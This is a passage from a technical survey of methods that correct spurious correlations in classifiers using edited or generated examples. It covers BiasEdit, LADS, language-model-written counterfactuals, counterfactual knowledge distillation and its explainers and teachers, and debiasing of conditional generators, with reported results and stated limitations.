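Here H is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an image belongs to the class. Suppose half of all images show waterbirds, and "water" appears in the keywords of 90% of the waterbird images and 5% of the landbird images. The mutual information between "water" and the class is then 0.62 bits. If "duck" appears in the keywords of 20% of the waterbird images and none of the landbird images, every image with that keyword shows a waterbird. But "duck" is rare, so its mutual information is only 0.11 bits, and BiasEdit would select "water" instead.

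BiasEdit removes the class name from the keywords and treats the strongest remaining keyword as the confounder. On Waterbirds with perfect correlation, it selected "water" and "forest", and on faces it selected "woman" for the young class and "man" for the old one. Statistics alone could not have identified the confounder. For the bird images, the method works if the vision-language model mentions backgrounds more reliably than the details of the birds. A model that tagged every duck, gull and pelican as "seabird" could lead BiasEdit to select the core feature by mistake.

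For every training image, the method then makes one edit that changes the confounder and one that changes the class. If each majority group had 500 images, the combined set of original and edited images would have 1,000 in each minority group, so the correlation would be slightly reversed, with a coefficient of −0.33. This reversal seems to do little harm. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 91.5% on images that follow the original correlation and rose from 21.7% to 58.3% on images that break it.

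These figures are lower than those for DDB and background randomization, but the test was much stricter. Seo and colleagues trained the networks from scratch, without ImageNet pretraining, and set aside a fifth of the biased training set for validation. No step used a real minority image. Of the editing methods described so far, only BiasEdit and ALIA have been tested on Waterbirds entirely under these conditions.

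BiasEdit made less difference on noisier data. On web photographs of doctors and nurses, where the confounder is sex, accuracy on images that break the correlation rose from 44.0% to 53.1%. Accuracy on the others fell by 4 points, so the average improved by only 2.5 points. In a study with 22 participants and 80 of these images, people still rated the edits highly, with averages of 4.1 out of 5 for making the intended change and 4.3 for preserving everything else.

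Older methods make new examples by recombining real ones, without a generator. SelecMix blends pairs of images, and DFA swaps internal features between them. Because these methods only rearrange what the training set contains, they need some way to separate the bird from the background. In tests by Seo and colleagues, SelecMix scored 54.7% on Waterbirds images that break the correlation, close to BiasEdit, but only 84.2% on the others. On faces, and on dogs and cats, both methods had lower average accuracy than ordinary training.

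### Shifting embeddings with text

Another option is to edit only an image's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside a network. *Using Language to Extend to Unseen Domains* (Dunlap, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) introduces LADS, which does this with CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in a shared space. Like A-ClArC, LADS shifts features from one background to another. A-ClArC needs a class with both backgrounds to find the direction of the shift, but LADS gets it from two sentences describing the backgrounds.

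A small network f learns to move each image embedding v. Its loss has two parts, weighted by a constant α:

L = α · [1 − cos(f(v) − v, t_new − t_old)] + (1 − α) · L_class

For a waterbird on water, t_old is the text embedding of "a photo of a waterbird on the water" and t_new is that of "a photo of a waterbird in the forest". The first part of the loss is small when the image embedding moves in the same direction as the change from t_old to t_new. L_class is small when CLIP still recognizes the moved embedding as a waterbird. CLIP classifies the background of each training image, so nobody needs to provide group labels. The final classifier is a linear layer trained on the original and moved embeddings.

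The training set had 4,795 images and the validation set 600, with no minority examples in either. Accuracy on test images from the absent groups rose from 62.3% to 71.8%, and accuracy on the majority groups stayed at about 98%. The improvement required both parts of the loss, since accuracy on the absent groups was about 59% with either one alone.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the meaning of the sentences. When Dunlap and colleagues used sentences about a disco and the Supreme Court instead of the forest and the water, accuracy on the absent groups was still 67.8%, so more than half of the improvement remained. With sentences that made no sense, it fell to 56.2%. Perhaps any shift that looks like a change of place makes the classifier rely less on the background. The ordinary classifier's result varied by almost 4 points between runs, so the exact share of the gain that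 remained is uncertain.

LADS needs no masks and creates no image artifacts, but it can only make changes that CLIP can represent. Dunlap and colleagues advise against using it when CLIP is poor at recognizing the classes or the confounder. In one experiment with two kinds of digit images, CLIP identified the kind correctly only about 20% of the time, and LADS did worse than zero-shot CLIP. LADS might have the same problem with a difference between two hospitals' stains.

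### Rewriting text

Text classifiers learn shortcuts from words. In the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, for example, "never" is a sign of contradiction, and a classifier may rely on the word without comparing the sentences. Editing can again go in either direction, by removing "never" while keeping the relation between the sentences, or by keeping "never" and changing the other sentence so that the contradiction disappears.

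People wrote the first such counterfactuals by hand or with templates, but language models now write many of them. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Jaimes (2025) finds the two-word phrases that most strongly predict a label and has a language model minimally edit the first sentence so that another label is correct. Several other models check the edits, and the phrase then occurs with both labels. *CoBA* (2025) breaks a text into triples of subject, relation and object, changes some of them, and has a language model write a new text from the changed triples. This allows larger changes than replacing single words.

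*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) measured how reliable such edits are. GPT-4o removed a suspicious pattern from each text, a program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model judged whether the label still applied. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept their label, so training on edits of this quality would mean about 6% wrong labels. Ravuru and Srivastava used the edits only to test classifiers, and found that removing the pattern changed BERT's predictions for 9 of 10 patterns and RoBERTa's for 6. Their correction relies on real texts, grouped by pattern and label, so it still needs examples of each combination. They also note that an edit can't hold everything else in a text constant, and the edits often removed several patterns at once.

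## Generating counterfactuals against the classifier itself

An editing model needs an instruction specifying what to change. BiasEdit chooses the change automatically, but it may pick the wrong keyword. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) instead alters each image in whatever way flips the classifier's decision, and the alteration shows which feature the classifier relies on.

Bender, Anders and colleagues developed the method while examining a detector for ovarian follicles in rats (*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, 2023). The detector did well on test images, but heatmaps of the pixels behind its decisions did not show it using the layers of cells that distinguish growing follicles from primordial ones, or show what it used instead. When the researchers trained a classifier on the detected follicles and altered images until its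 prediction flipped, the follicles changed in size. A heatmap can mark a region of an image but can't show that its size matters.

### One round of CFKD

The method needs a biased classifier, a counterfactual explainer and a teacher. The explainer is a program that alters an image until the classifier changes its decision. One round has five steps:

1. Take a training image and choose a target class other than its own.
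2. Let the explainer alter the image until the classifier predicts the target class.
3. Ask the teacher whether the core feature has really changed.
4. If it has not, the counterfactual is false. Add it to the training set under the original label.
5. After going through all the images, retrain or fine-tune the classifier on the enlarged set.

The next round starts with the corrected classifier, which may now rely on a different feature. Feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as true, helps decide when to stop.

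In the version of CelebA with watermarks, smiling faces usually have an opaque watermark and other faces a faint one. The explainer may change the classifier's prediction for a face that isn't smiling to "smiling" just by making the watermark more opaque. The mouth hasn't changed, so the teacher still labels the face "not smiling". The image is then added to the training set with that label, providing an example of a combination that was rare or missing in the training data.

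### Why false counterfactuals land in the empty groups

The earlier model with two coordinates, ±2 for the background and ±1 for the bird, shows why this happens so often. When the correlation is perfect, all training images are at (2, 1) or (−2, −1). Suppose the classifier has learned the score

score = 2 × background + 1 × bird

and predicts "waterbird" when the score is positive. A waterbird on water scores 5. The explainer has three ways to alter it:

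| Change | New position | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | (−2, 1) | −3 | Landbird |
| Bird only | (2, −1) | 3 | Waterbird |
| Both | (−2, −1) | −5 | Landbird |

Only one single-feature change flips the decision, and it produces a waterbird on land, which the training set lacks. Similarly, a landbird on land becomes a landbird on water. If this works for all 1,000 images in the perfectly correlated example, each of the four groups ends up with 500 images and the correlation is zero.

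The teacher only had to answer whether the picture still showed a waterbird, so nobody had to identify the background as the confounder. The question would be the same if the classifier relied on a watermark or the color of the sky. But the teacher must know the core feature, which cannot be identified from a perfectly correlated dataset.

The last row of the table shows how an explainer can fail by changing the bird and the background together, so that a waterbird on water becomes a landbird on land. The classifier's decision flips and the teacher agrees that the class has changed, but the training set already has plenty of such images. The 2025 paper on CFKD by Bender and colleagues mentions this swapping of majority groups as a weakness of older explainers.

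How far the image is changed also matters. In the example, the decision flips once the background passes −0.5, where the picture shows something between water and land. Training on such borderline images would barely move the classifier's decision boundary. Bender, Anders and colleagues therefore kept changing the image until the classifier gave the target class a probability of 80%. With the usual logistic function, this moves the background to about −1.2. Going further would make the images more informative, but they could lose their connection to the original.

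### What happens to true counterfactuals

The published descriptions of CFKD differ on what to do with a counterfactual when the teacher finds that its class has changed. The 2023 algorithm adds these true counterfactuals to the training set under their new label. The 2025 paper describes the same step in its text, but its algorithm adds only the false ones. In their 2026 study, Delzer and Bender report discarding the true ones because these usually fall into the majority groups and would increase the imbalance.

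This fits the example, where the only true counterfactual that flips the decision is a landbird on land. If the classifier were less biased, with a score of 1 × background + 3 × bird, changing only the bird would flip the decision and produce a landbird on water, a useful addition to the training set. Discarding that image would still do little harm, since the classifier already labels it correctly, whereas it mislabels every false counterfactual.

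### How the explainer alters an image

The obvious way to flip a decision is to change the image using the classifier's gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the prediction. This usually produces an adversarial example, an image with faint noise that fools the classifier but looks unchanged to a person, so a teacher could learn nothing from it about the classifier's strategy.

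To avoid this, an explainer can describe the image by the internal code z of a generator g and alter the code instead of the pixels:

z ← z + η · ∂f_target(g(z)) / ∂z

Here f_target is the classifier's probability for the target class and η is the step size. Because the generator produces every altered image, changes tend to look like real variation between images. Bender, Anders and colleagues used an invertible generator called a normalizing flow.

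Later versions of CFKD use the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which passes the gradients through a diffusion model. Delzer and Bender describe three further components. The first is a network trained to imitate the classifier but with smoother gradients. SCE follows these gradients because a search that follows the original classifier's irregular ones may get stuck at an adversarial example, and such examples can exist even among realistic images.

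The second component restricts each counterfactual to one feature, which prevents the swap between majority groups. The third blocks directions that earlier counterfactuals of the same image used. If the first counterfactual of a face changed the watermark, the next has to change something else, perhaps the mouth. This can expose several shortcuts in one round, so the method can in principle correct for several confounders at once.

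The 2025 paper tested how much the explainer matters by replacing SCE with three older diffusion-based methods. The table shows average group accuracy in percent, with 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.96.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
| CelebA smiling | 51.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

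ACE matches SCE on the watermark but brings no improvement on the other two datasets. Bender and colleagues attribute such failures partly to a bias toward features that cover few pixels. A watermark fills one corner, whereas background brightness and tissue stain affect most of the image. On Camelyon17, DiME and FastDiME made the classifier worse.

### The teacher

The 2025 paper compares four kinds of teacher:

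- A human teacher sees the original and the counterfactual side by side and clicks one of two buttons to keep or discard the counterfactual. This takes knowledge of the subject but none of machine learning.
- A mask-based teacher has a map M of each image, with +1 on pixels that belong to the core feature and −1 elsewhere. It multiplies the size of the change at each pixel by M and adds up the results. A negative sum means that most of the change lies outside the core feature, so the counterfactual counts as false.
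- An oracle is a second classifier, trained on data without the spurious correlation. If it agrees with the biased classifier about the altered image, the counterfactual counts as true.
- A random teacher keeps or discards each counterfactual with equal probability, as a control.

The test ran one round of CFKD on Squares with a correlation of 0.6, meaning that 80% of the images were aligned. The human, mask-based and oracle teachers all improved the classifier, and the oracle improved it most. Random feedback reduced it to chance-level performance. The improvement therefore depends on the quality of the teacher's feedback, not just on the additional images.

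Random feedback does so much damage because one of the teacher's two possible mistakes adds mislabeled images to the training set. If the teacher takes a true counterfactual for a false one, a picture that now shows a landbird is added with the label "waterbird". The opposite mistake only leaves out a useful image. A teacher should therefore discard doubtful cases. The experiment doesn't show how many mistakes are tolerable, since it tested only competent teachers and random feedback.

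The mask-based teacher can make the harmful mistake too. Suppose the small square measures 8 by 8 pixels in a 64-by-64 image. If the brightness of each of its 64 pixels changes by 1.0, they contribute +64 to the sum. A change of 0.02 in each of the 4,032 background pixels contributes about −81, so the sum is negative and the teacher marks the counterfactual as false, even though the class has changed. Masks also don't help when the core feature and the confounder occupy the same pixels, as with cells and their stain.

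The Squares dataset is easy for a person, and a correlation of 0.6 leaves many real exceptions. The 2023 paper includes a harder test, in which hair color was perfectly correlated with a slight shift in the brightness of the whole photograph. Human teachers, oracle teachers and a quicker form of human feedback all gave similar results. In the quicker form, a program maps the counterfactuals by kind of change, and a person draws boxes around the clusters that show an invalid strategy.

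For follicles, only human feedback was available, since no one had a dataset without the correlation. At first, the explainer changed a growing follicle's size to turn it into a primordial one. After three rounds of feedback with 100 counterfactuals each, it tried to remove layers of cells instead. This suggests that the classifier had begun to use the right feature, but the 2023 paper doesn't report its accuracy.

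### What the oracle knows

For most of their experiments, Delzer and Bender used an oracle trained on a version of each dataset in which all groups were the same size. In the bird example, such an oracle would have learned from many real photographs of waterbirds on land. The classifier being corrected is not trained on those photographs, but it receives the oracle's feedback on every counterfactual. The oracle therefore provides information about the missing groups even when the classifier's training set has none of their images.

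Bender, Anders and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle is unsuitable for real use. Anyone who had the balanced data could train the final classifier on them and would not need CFKD. The oracle stands in for a human expert, because judging thousands of images by hand is slow and hard to reproduce. Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images. At five seconds per decision, a person would need about five and a half hours to judge all 4,000.

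Whether an oracle is a fair substitute for a human depends on the task. Most people can tell whether a face is smiling, whatever the watermark looks like, so a human would probably do about as well as an oracle. Judging whether altered tissue still contains cancer is harder, and a pathologist may disagree with a model trained on balanced data. The Camelyon17 experiments used the oracle, so they don't show how well a pathologist would do.

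The oracle also complicates comparisons because it gives CFKD access to a model trained on balanced data, which the competing methods lacked. Those methods did receive perfect group labels, which the 2025 paper describes as putting CFKD at a disadvantage.

### Faster counterfactuals for foundation models

SCE is slow because each counterfactual takes many steps, and each step requires passing gradients through the diffusion model. It produces about 0.02 counterfactuals per second on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, so 4,000 of them take more than two days. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) introduced DiDAE, a faster explainer that needs no gradients. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) extended it later that year.

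DiDAE uses a foundation model such as CLIP, whose parameters stay fixed, to turn an image into an embedding z. A "dictionary" lists directions in the embedding space, ideally one for each visual feature. To alter feature k, DiDAE moves the embedding along the corresponding direction v_k:

z′ = z + δ · v_k

A diffusion model trained to reconstruct images from their embeddings then turns z′ back into an image. DiDAE first runs this model in reverse on the original image and saves the resulting noise, which preserves details such as pose and layout. The model then starts from that noise with the altered embedding z′, so it produces a version of the original image instead of a new one.

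DiDAE uses the classifier only to choose the direction of each edit. It fits a linear function of the embedding that approximates the classifier, then uses this function to determine whether raising or lowering a feature would bring the decision closer to flipping. It then moves the feature to the lowest or highest value found in the validation images. In the bird example, the background feature moves from 2 to −2 and crosses the decision boundary at −0.5. The bird feature can move only from 1 to −1, which doesn't reach the boundary at −4, so the decision doesn't flip. CFKD discards edits that don't flip the decision before the teacher sees them.

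In Bender and Morik's experiments, CFKD with DiDAE raised average group accuracy from 51.1% to 91.9% on Squares and from 74.3% to 78.3% on CelebA hair color. The later paper measures improvement by "Gain", the share of the remaining error that the correction removes:

Gain = (corrected accuracy − original accuracy) / (100% − original accuracy)

For example, if average group accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the Gain is 50%. The table compares the extended version with SCE. The aligned share was 98% on the first two datasets and 100% on Camelyon17.

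| Dataset | SCE, images per second | DiDAE, images per second | SCE, Gain (%) | DiDAE, Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 0.02 | 47.8 | 90.6 | 77.0 |
| CelebA hair color | 0.02 | 14.3 | 23.4 | 35.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 22.2 | 35.0 |

At these speeds, DiDAE generates 4,000 counterfactuals in about a minute and a half on Squares and just over three hours on Camelyon17. SCE repaired the classifier better on Squares, where the two features occupy separate parts of the image. DiDAE did clearly better on hair color. Its lead on Camelyon17 is uncertain because its Gain varied by about 10 points between runs and SCE had only one run.

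The same experiments cast some doubt on the earlier comparison of explainers. In the 2025 paper, neither ACE nor DiME achieved any Gain on Squares. Over four new runs, ACE's Gain averaged 38.8%, with a standard deviation just as large, and DiME's averaged 69.1%. SCE still came first, but a single run gives little evidence of how well the weaker explainers work.

### Directions, labels and cheaper feedback

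DiDAE can reduce the teacher's work because each direction has a fixed meaning. A person looks at a collage of before-and-after pairs for one direction and makes a single decision for all of them. That decision also applies to other classifiers that use the same embeddings. With 10 directions, 3 classifiers and 100 counterfactuals for each combination, this means 10 decisions instead of 3,000.

On Squares, this shortcut did not reduce the Gain, which was 80.1% compared with 79.2% for an oracle that judged every image. On hair color, it reduced the Gain from 32.7% to 20.9%. The directions for hair color do not separate hair from other features as cleanly, so a single decision lets in bad counterfactuals along with good ones.

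The results also depend on where the directions come from. For Squares and hair color, Bender, Kunz and colleagues fitted them to annotated attributes, including the confounder. This loses one of CFKD's main advantages, that nobody has to name the confounder. On Squares, directions found without annotations did almost as well, with a Gain of 78.2%, but the foundation model for that dataset had learned from the true brightness values. The Camelyon17 experiment is better evidence that DiDAE can work without annotations, because its directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each embedding with a few active features.

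Because the confounder's direction is known in DiDAE, a developer could also remove it from the embeddings, much as P-ClArC does. For linear classifiers built on the foundation model, this worked less well than CFKD, with a Gain of 53.4% on Squares and 22.6% on hair color, compared with 84.7% and 70.6% for CFKD. Bender, Kunz and colleagues suggest that a foundation model stores the same information along several directions, so removing one leaves the others, whereas altering the picture changes them all.

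DiDAE can also search for shortcuts that nobody suspects. In a test on ImageNet photographs, a classifier had to tell freight cars from passenger cars. DiDAE ranked the 6,144 directions in a public dictionary by how many altered pictures flipped the classifier's decision. A direction that changed the body of the car came first, followed by rail tracks and graffiti. The first author acted as teacher and marked the tracks as spurious, and one round of CFKD raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. The gain is small because the classifier was already accurate, but the test involved neither a planted confounder nor an oracle.

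### Where the method breaks down

An image has one possible target in a two-class dataset but 59 in NICO++, which has 60 classes, and a shortcut might affect any of them. Generating one counterfactual per target for all 62,657 training images would produce about 3.7 million counterfactuals. This would take SCE almost six years on one processor, and about three days even at DiDAE's speed on CelebA. A developer could limit the search to classes that the classifier often confuses, but this could miss a shortcut that works perfectly on the training data, because it causes no confusion there.

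Heavy computation is a problem with two classes as well. Delzer and Bender found CFKD the most computationally demanding of the five methods they tested, even though they ran only one round and retrained only the last layer.

The most basic limit is that the explainer must be able to alter the confounder. SCE separates features by their place in the image and blocks regions it has already changed, so it has trouble with overlapping features. Bender and Morik report that it rarely finds more than two different counterfactuals for one image. If it cannot change the confounder alone, it may change the core feature too. The teacher will then accept the counterfactuals as true, and feedback accuracy will be high even though the classifier is still biased.

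DiDAE can separate overlapping features if its dictionary has a direction for each, but it changes one feature at a time. When a classifier relies about equally on two features, changing one leaves the other still indicating the original class, so the decision flips only about half the time. On hair color, 58.9% of images had a DiDAE counterfactual that flipped both the classifier and an independently trained copy, compared with 96.5% for SCE. On ImageNet, many of DiDAE's edits were also far from minimal. Editing along the "tracks" direction often recomposed the whole scene and sometimes removed the train car.

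CFKD failed in one test for no clear reason. Delzer and Bender tested a version of Camelyon17 with a single small group, in which healthy tissue came equally from both hospitals but only 2% of the cancer images came from one of them. CFKD left average group accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. With the same hospitals and stains, CFKD raised average group accuracy by 23 points when both minority groups were small, so overlap between the stain and the cells does not seem to explain the failure. An independent replication might help explain the difference, but Sidney Bender is an author of all five CFKD studies described here, and the 2026 reproducibility study has the same CFKD accuracies as the 2025 paper on all five datasets they share.

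## What the generator must be able to do

Sampling, editing and searching for counterfactuals all need a generator that can combine a waterbird with a land background, even though the two may never have occurred together in its own training data. If the generator starts from a real photograph, it has to change the background without changing the bird. The label "waterbird" must still be correct, the image should look like the photographs the classifier will be used on, and the generated images should vary as much as real photographs of waterbirds on land. A generator can meet one of these requirements and fail another, so each needs a separate test.

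### Why generators inherit the correlation

A conditional generator learns to produce images that match the training images with the same label. If 98% of the training waterbirds are over water, a generator that matched them perfectly would also put 98% of its waterbirds over water. If all the training waterbirds are over water, it would never generate one on land.

In practice, generators often make the imbalance in their training data worse. *Breaking the Spurious Causality of Conditional Generation via Fairness Intervention* (Nam, Mo and colleagues, 2022) reports this for generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator in which one network makes images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. By a classifier's estimate, men made up 5.85% of the blond people in CelebA but only 3.97% of those that a GAN generated. In a dataset of colored digits,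 20% of the training images broke the link between digit and color, but only 0.16% of the generated images did.

Their remedy, fairness intervention with corrective sampling (FICS), has two stages. During training, a penalty encourages the generator to make images that a biased classifier gets wrong, since these often belong to a minority group. The generator minimizes

GAN loss + λ × Σ CE(f_b(G(z, y)), y′)

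where G(z, y) is the image generated for class y from noise z, f_b is the biased classifier, CE is the cross-entropy loss, and the sum runs over all classes y′ other than y. After training, rejection sampling keeps each image with a probability proportional to p_data(x) / p_gen(x), the ratio of its probability in the real data to its probability under the generator. The discriminator's output D gives an estimate of this ratio, D / (1 − D).

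FICS raised the share of men among the generated blond people to 6.13%, close to the share in the data. Going beyond that required 4,000 extra images with the desired share of men. With a target of 50%, FICS reached 27.0% when these images had no labels for sex and 47.1% when they did.

If the training data has no waterbirds on land, p_data is zero for such an image, so rejection sampling would discard any that the generator made. The penalty might push the generator toward them, but the discriminator would classify them as unlike the real data. The 4,000 extra images would also have to include real waterbirds on land. A developer could skip the correction and pick out the minority images from the generator's output, but this requires generating more images as the minority gets rarer. Collecting 1,000 takes about 25,000 generated images at a rate of 3.97% and 625,000 at a rate of 0.16%.

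A correction for diffusion models, published in November 2026, has a similar limit. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, fine-tune an existing model instead of training a new one. Their method, DR-Diff, replaces the usual training target, the noise ε, with

ε̃ = ε̂ + η·w·(ε − ε̂), with w = P(class) / P(class | confounder)

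where ε̂ is the existing model's prediction and η is a step size. "Doubly robust" refers to two ways in which the correction can work. If ε̂ is already right, the added term averages out to zero whatever the weight. If ε̂ is wrong but the weight is right, the term moves the model in the right direction.

In the earlier dataset with scarce groups, the weights are the same as in importance weighting, 25 for a waterbird on land and about 0.51 for a waterbird on water. The proof that the correction reduces the error requires η·w to be below 2, so Sakurai and Yamanishi set η to 1 and cap w at 1.9, which reduces the ratio between the two weights from 49 to less than 4. When the group is absent, the weight is again undefined, and the theory excludes this case by assuming that every combination has a probability above zero. The method also needs a confounder label for each example.

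Sakurai and Yamanishi tested DR-Diff on simulated data, tables and text embeddings, but not on images. In one simulated test, the model had to generate a combination in a region without training data, and the median distance between generated and true samples fell only from 0.734 to 0.719. Even there, the model could extrapolate from nearby values because the confounder was continuous, unlike the background of a Waterbirds photograph, which is either land or water.

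### Drawing a combination that no training image shows

If the generator takes the class and the background as separate inputs, a developer can at least request a waterbird on land. *CoInD* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) measures how often such requests succeed. Its conformity score is the share of generated images in which separate classifiers find all the requested attributes. The table shows this score in percent for diffusion models trained on handwritten digits in ten colors.

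| Combinations in the training data | Both attributes in one request | Separate predictions added up |
|---|---|---|
| All, equally often | 99.98 | 98.15 |
| All, unequally often | 99.98 | 86.10 |
| Only some | 33.14 | 7.40 |

The last column uses the sum

s(x | digit) + s(x | color) − s(x)

where s is the score, the direction in which a small change to the image x makes it more probable. The sum fails because each part carries the correlation with it. If every training waterbird is over water, the model's idea of "waterbird" includes water, which conflicts with the request for land.

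CoInD adds a penalty during training that pulls the two columns together:

‖s(x | y, a) − s(x | y) − s(x | a) + s(x)‖²

This raised the 7.40% to 52.4%. On simple rendered scenes with six attributes, conformity rose from 51.6% to 91.1%.

Faces were much harder. Gaudi and colleagues removed all smiling men from the training data and kept the other three groups. When they requested smiling men, an ordinary diffusion model produced them 2.5% of the time and CoInD 8.6% of the time. Using a separate model for each attribute gave 24.2%, but the faces were less realistic. If the task were to recognize smiles, the conformity score would count harmful failures, such as a man who isn't smiling, the same as harmless ones, such as a smiling woman.

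CoInD assumes that every attribute value occurs somewhere in the training data and that each training combination differs from some other training combination in only one attribute. Like CRM's condition, this holds when only waterbirds on land are absent but fails when the correlation is perfect. *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar condition, reference coverage, which requires the data to contain one combination and every combination that differs from it in exactly one attribute. The paper also proves that the remaining data do not determine the missing group's full distribution without further assumptions.

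One option is CRM's additive energy assumption, which gives a formula for the missing group's distribution in terms of the other three. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires et al., 2026) explains why ordinary diffusion models often fail to sample from such a formula even when it is correct. First, the formula no longer holds at the intermediate steps of generation, where noise has been added, though recent sampling methods correct for this. Second, the model has to evaluate all three known distributions in the region of the missing group, where it has had little or no training data.

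The four Gaussian clouds from the discussion of CRM show how quickly this gets worse. The formula gives the missing cloud at (−1, −1) exactly, but at that point the density of the opposite cloud, centered at (1, 1), is only e⁻⁴ of its peak, or about 2%. If the clouds were three times as far apart, this fraction would be e⁻³⁶, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and no training example would come near that point. Soiffer and colleagues found that the resulting errors were often larger than the sampling errors, and that correcting for the sampling errors could make the images worse. They conjecture that in some realistic settings no change to the sampling procedure can solve the problem.

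Larger datasets don't seem to solve the problem either. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports that accuracy on unseen combinations fell as more combinations were missing from training, and that additional data helped only a little. According to *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), coarse or incomplete labels make generalization to new combinations worse, so class names alone are poor labels for training a generator. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) instead starts from a single real image of the missing combination, so it requires that such an image be available.

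### Changing one feature and keeping the label true

A generator can produce a convincing edit that changes the wrong feature. In *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023) added a black dot to most of the chest X-rays that showed pneumonia. They then trained a generator to make sick patients' X-rays look healthy and vice versa, guided by a classifier that had learned to rely on the dot. The generator changed the dot but had little effect on the signs of disease.

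The usual measures didn't reveal this. The edited images were 98% similar to the originals in structure, and the classifier's output changed by 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, both of which normally indicate a good counterfactual. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier, d, to detect the dot and measured |d(x) − d(x′)|, how much its output changed between the original x and the edited image x′. The change was 0.80 when the biased classifier guided the edits and 0.12 when a GroupDRO classifier did.

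Such an edit is a false counterfactual. It is useful for training if the image keeps its original label, but harmful if the image is given the new one. A developer therefore needs a check for each feature. For example, moving a waterbird onto land should change the output of a background classifier but not that of a bird classifier.

In *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (September 2026) applied checks of this kind to CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Their generator takes as inputs the patient's age, sex, lung size and whether there is pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. When they changed the effusion input, a separate predictor found the wrong result in 6% to 7% of the images. When they changed the lung size input, the effusion also changed in about 30% of the images, even with the better versions of the generator. Fluid compresses the lungs, so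 the two features are hard to separate. If effusion were the class, about 30% of the images with altered lung size would have the wrong label.

The way the generator handles other variables also matters. Older patients have effusions more often, and one version of the generator used this association to choose a new age whenever it changed the effusion. The apparent age then shifted by 9.7 years on average, compared with 3.5 to 3.8 years in the versions that kept the age fixed. When Ibrahim and colleagues used the generated images to balance effusion between the sexes, this version strengthened the correlation between effusion and age.

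### Realism and variety

The standard measure of realism is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images and is lower when the two sets are more alike. Measuring it for waterbirds on land requires real images of waterbirds on land, which the dataset lacks. A developer can measure FID over the whole dataset instead, but a generator that makes realistic waterbirds on water and never produces one on land could still get a low FID.

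Realism and variety can also conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues compared counterfactuals of real X-rays with images sampled from scratch. In the version of the generator that follows a causal diagram of the variables, the counterfactuals were more realistic, with an FID of 1.7 compared with 3.3 for the sampled images. The sampled images were more varied, especially when few real images had labels. Their features were farther apart on average, and they spread more evenly over clusters. Counterfactuals usually produced the better classifier when all the real images had labels, but sampled images did when only 1% or 5% had them, probably because there were too few labeled originals to edit.

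The generated images of a group can also lack variety in one attribute. Gaudi and colleagues trained models on data in which some combinations of digit and color were rare, then asked for the digit 4 without specifying a color. The entropy of the colors was 1.71 bits for an ordinary diffusion model and 2.63 bits for CoInD, equivalent to about three and six equally common colors, out of ten in the dataset.

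### Generators with and without outside knowledge

In their main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues trained a generator only on a biased set of X-rays, selected so that most men were healthy and most women had an effusion. The generator then made one new image for every real one, with the correlation reversed, and they trained a classifier on both sets. The table shows the classifier's AUC on unbiased test images, in percent; an AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. For each kind of generated image, the table gives the best result from three versions of the generator.

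| Images that follow the correlation | Real only | Real and sampled | Real and counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.4 | 92.0 | 91.9 |
| 80% | 86.4 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| 90% | 85.1 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| 95% | 81.8 | 83.6 | 84.3 |

When the correlation was perfect, the AUC was 50.3% with real images alone and at most 51.8% with sampled images added. Adding one version of the counterfactuals raised it to 52.7%. The generator's training data contained no men with an effusion and no women without one, so nothing in it showed which parts of an X-ray depend on sex and which on the disease. When the correlation was 95% or lower, the remaining exceptions provided some evidence of this, but the improvement was never more than about 2.5 points.

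A generator pretrained on web images may already be able to produce images like the missing ones. *From Majority to Minority*, a 2024 study of skin lesions by Wang, Chung and colleagues, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on photographs of seven conditions on light skin. It then used the model to redraw each photograph five times, with a prompt for dark skin. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three classifiers on 291 photographs of dark skin.

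| Training images | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin only | 55.6 | 49.4 | 57.7 |
| Light skin and generated | 58.1 | 56.5 | 61.0 |
| Light skin and 56 photographs of dark skin | 58.8 | 50.3 | 62.0 |
| The same 56, light skin and generated | 63.7 | 61.3 | 71.2 |

The generated images helped every classifier even when no real photographs of dark skin were available. But for two of the three classifiers, 56 real photographs helped more than 6,140 generated images did. The best results came from using the real photographs to train both the generator and the classifier.

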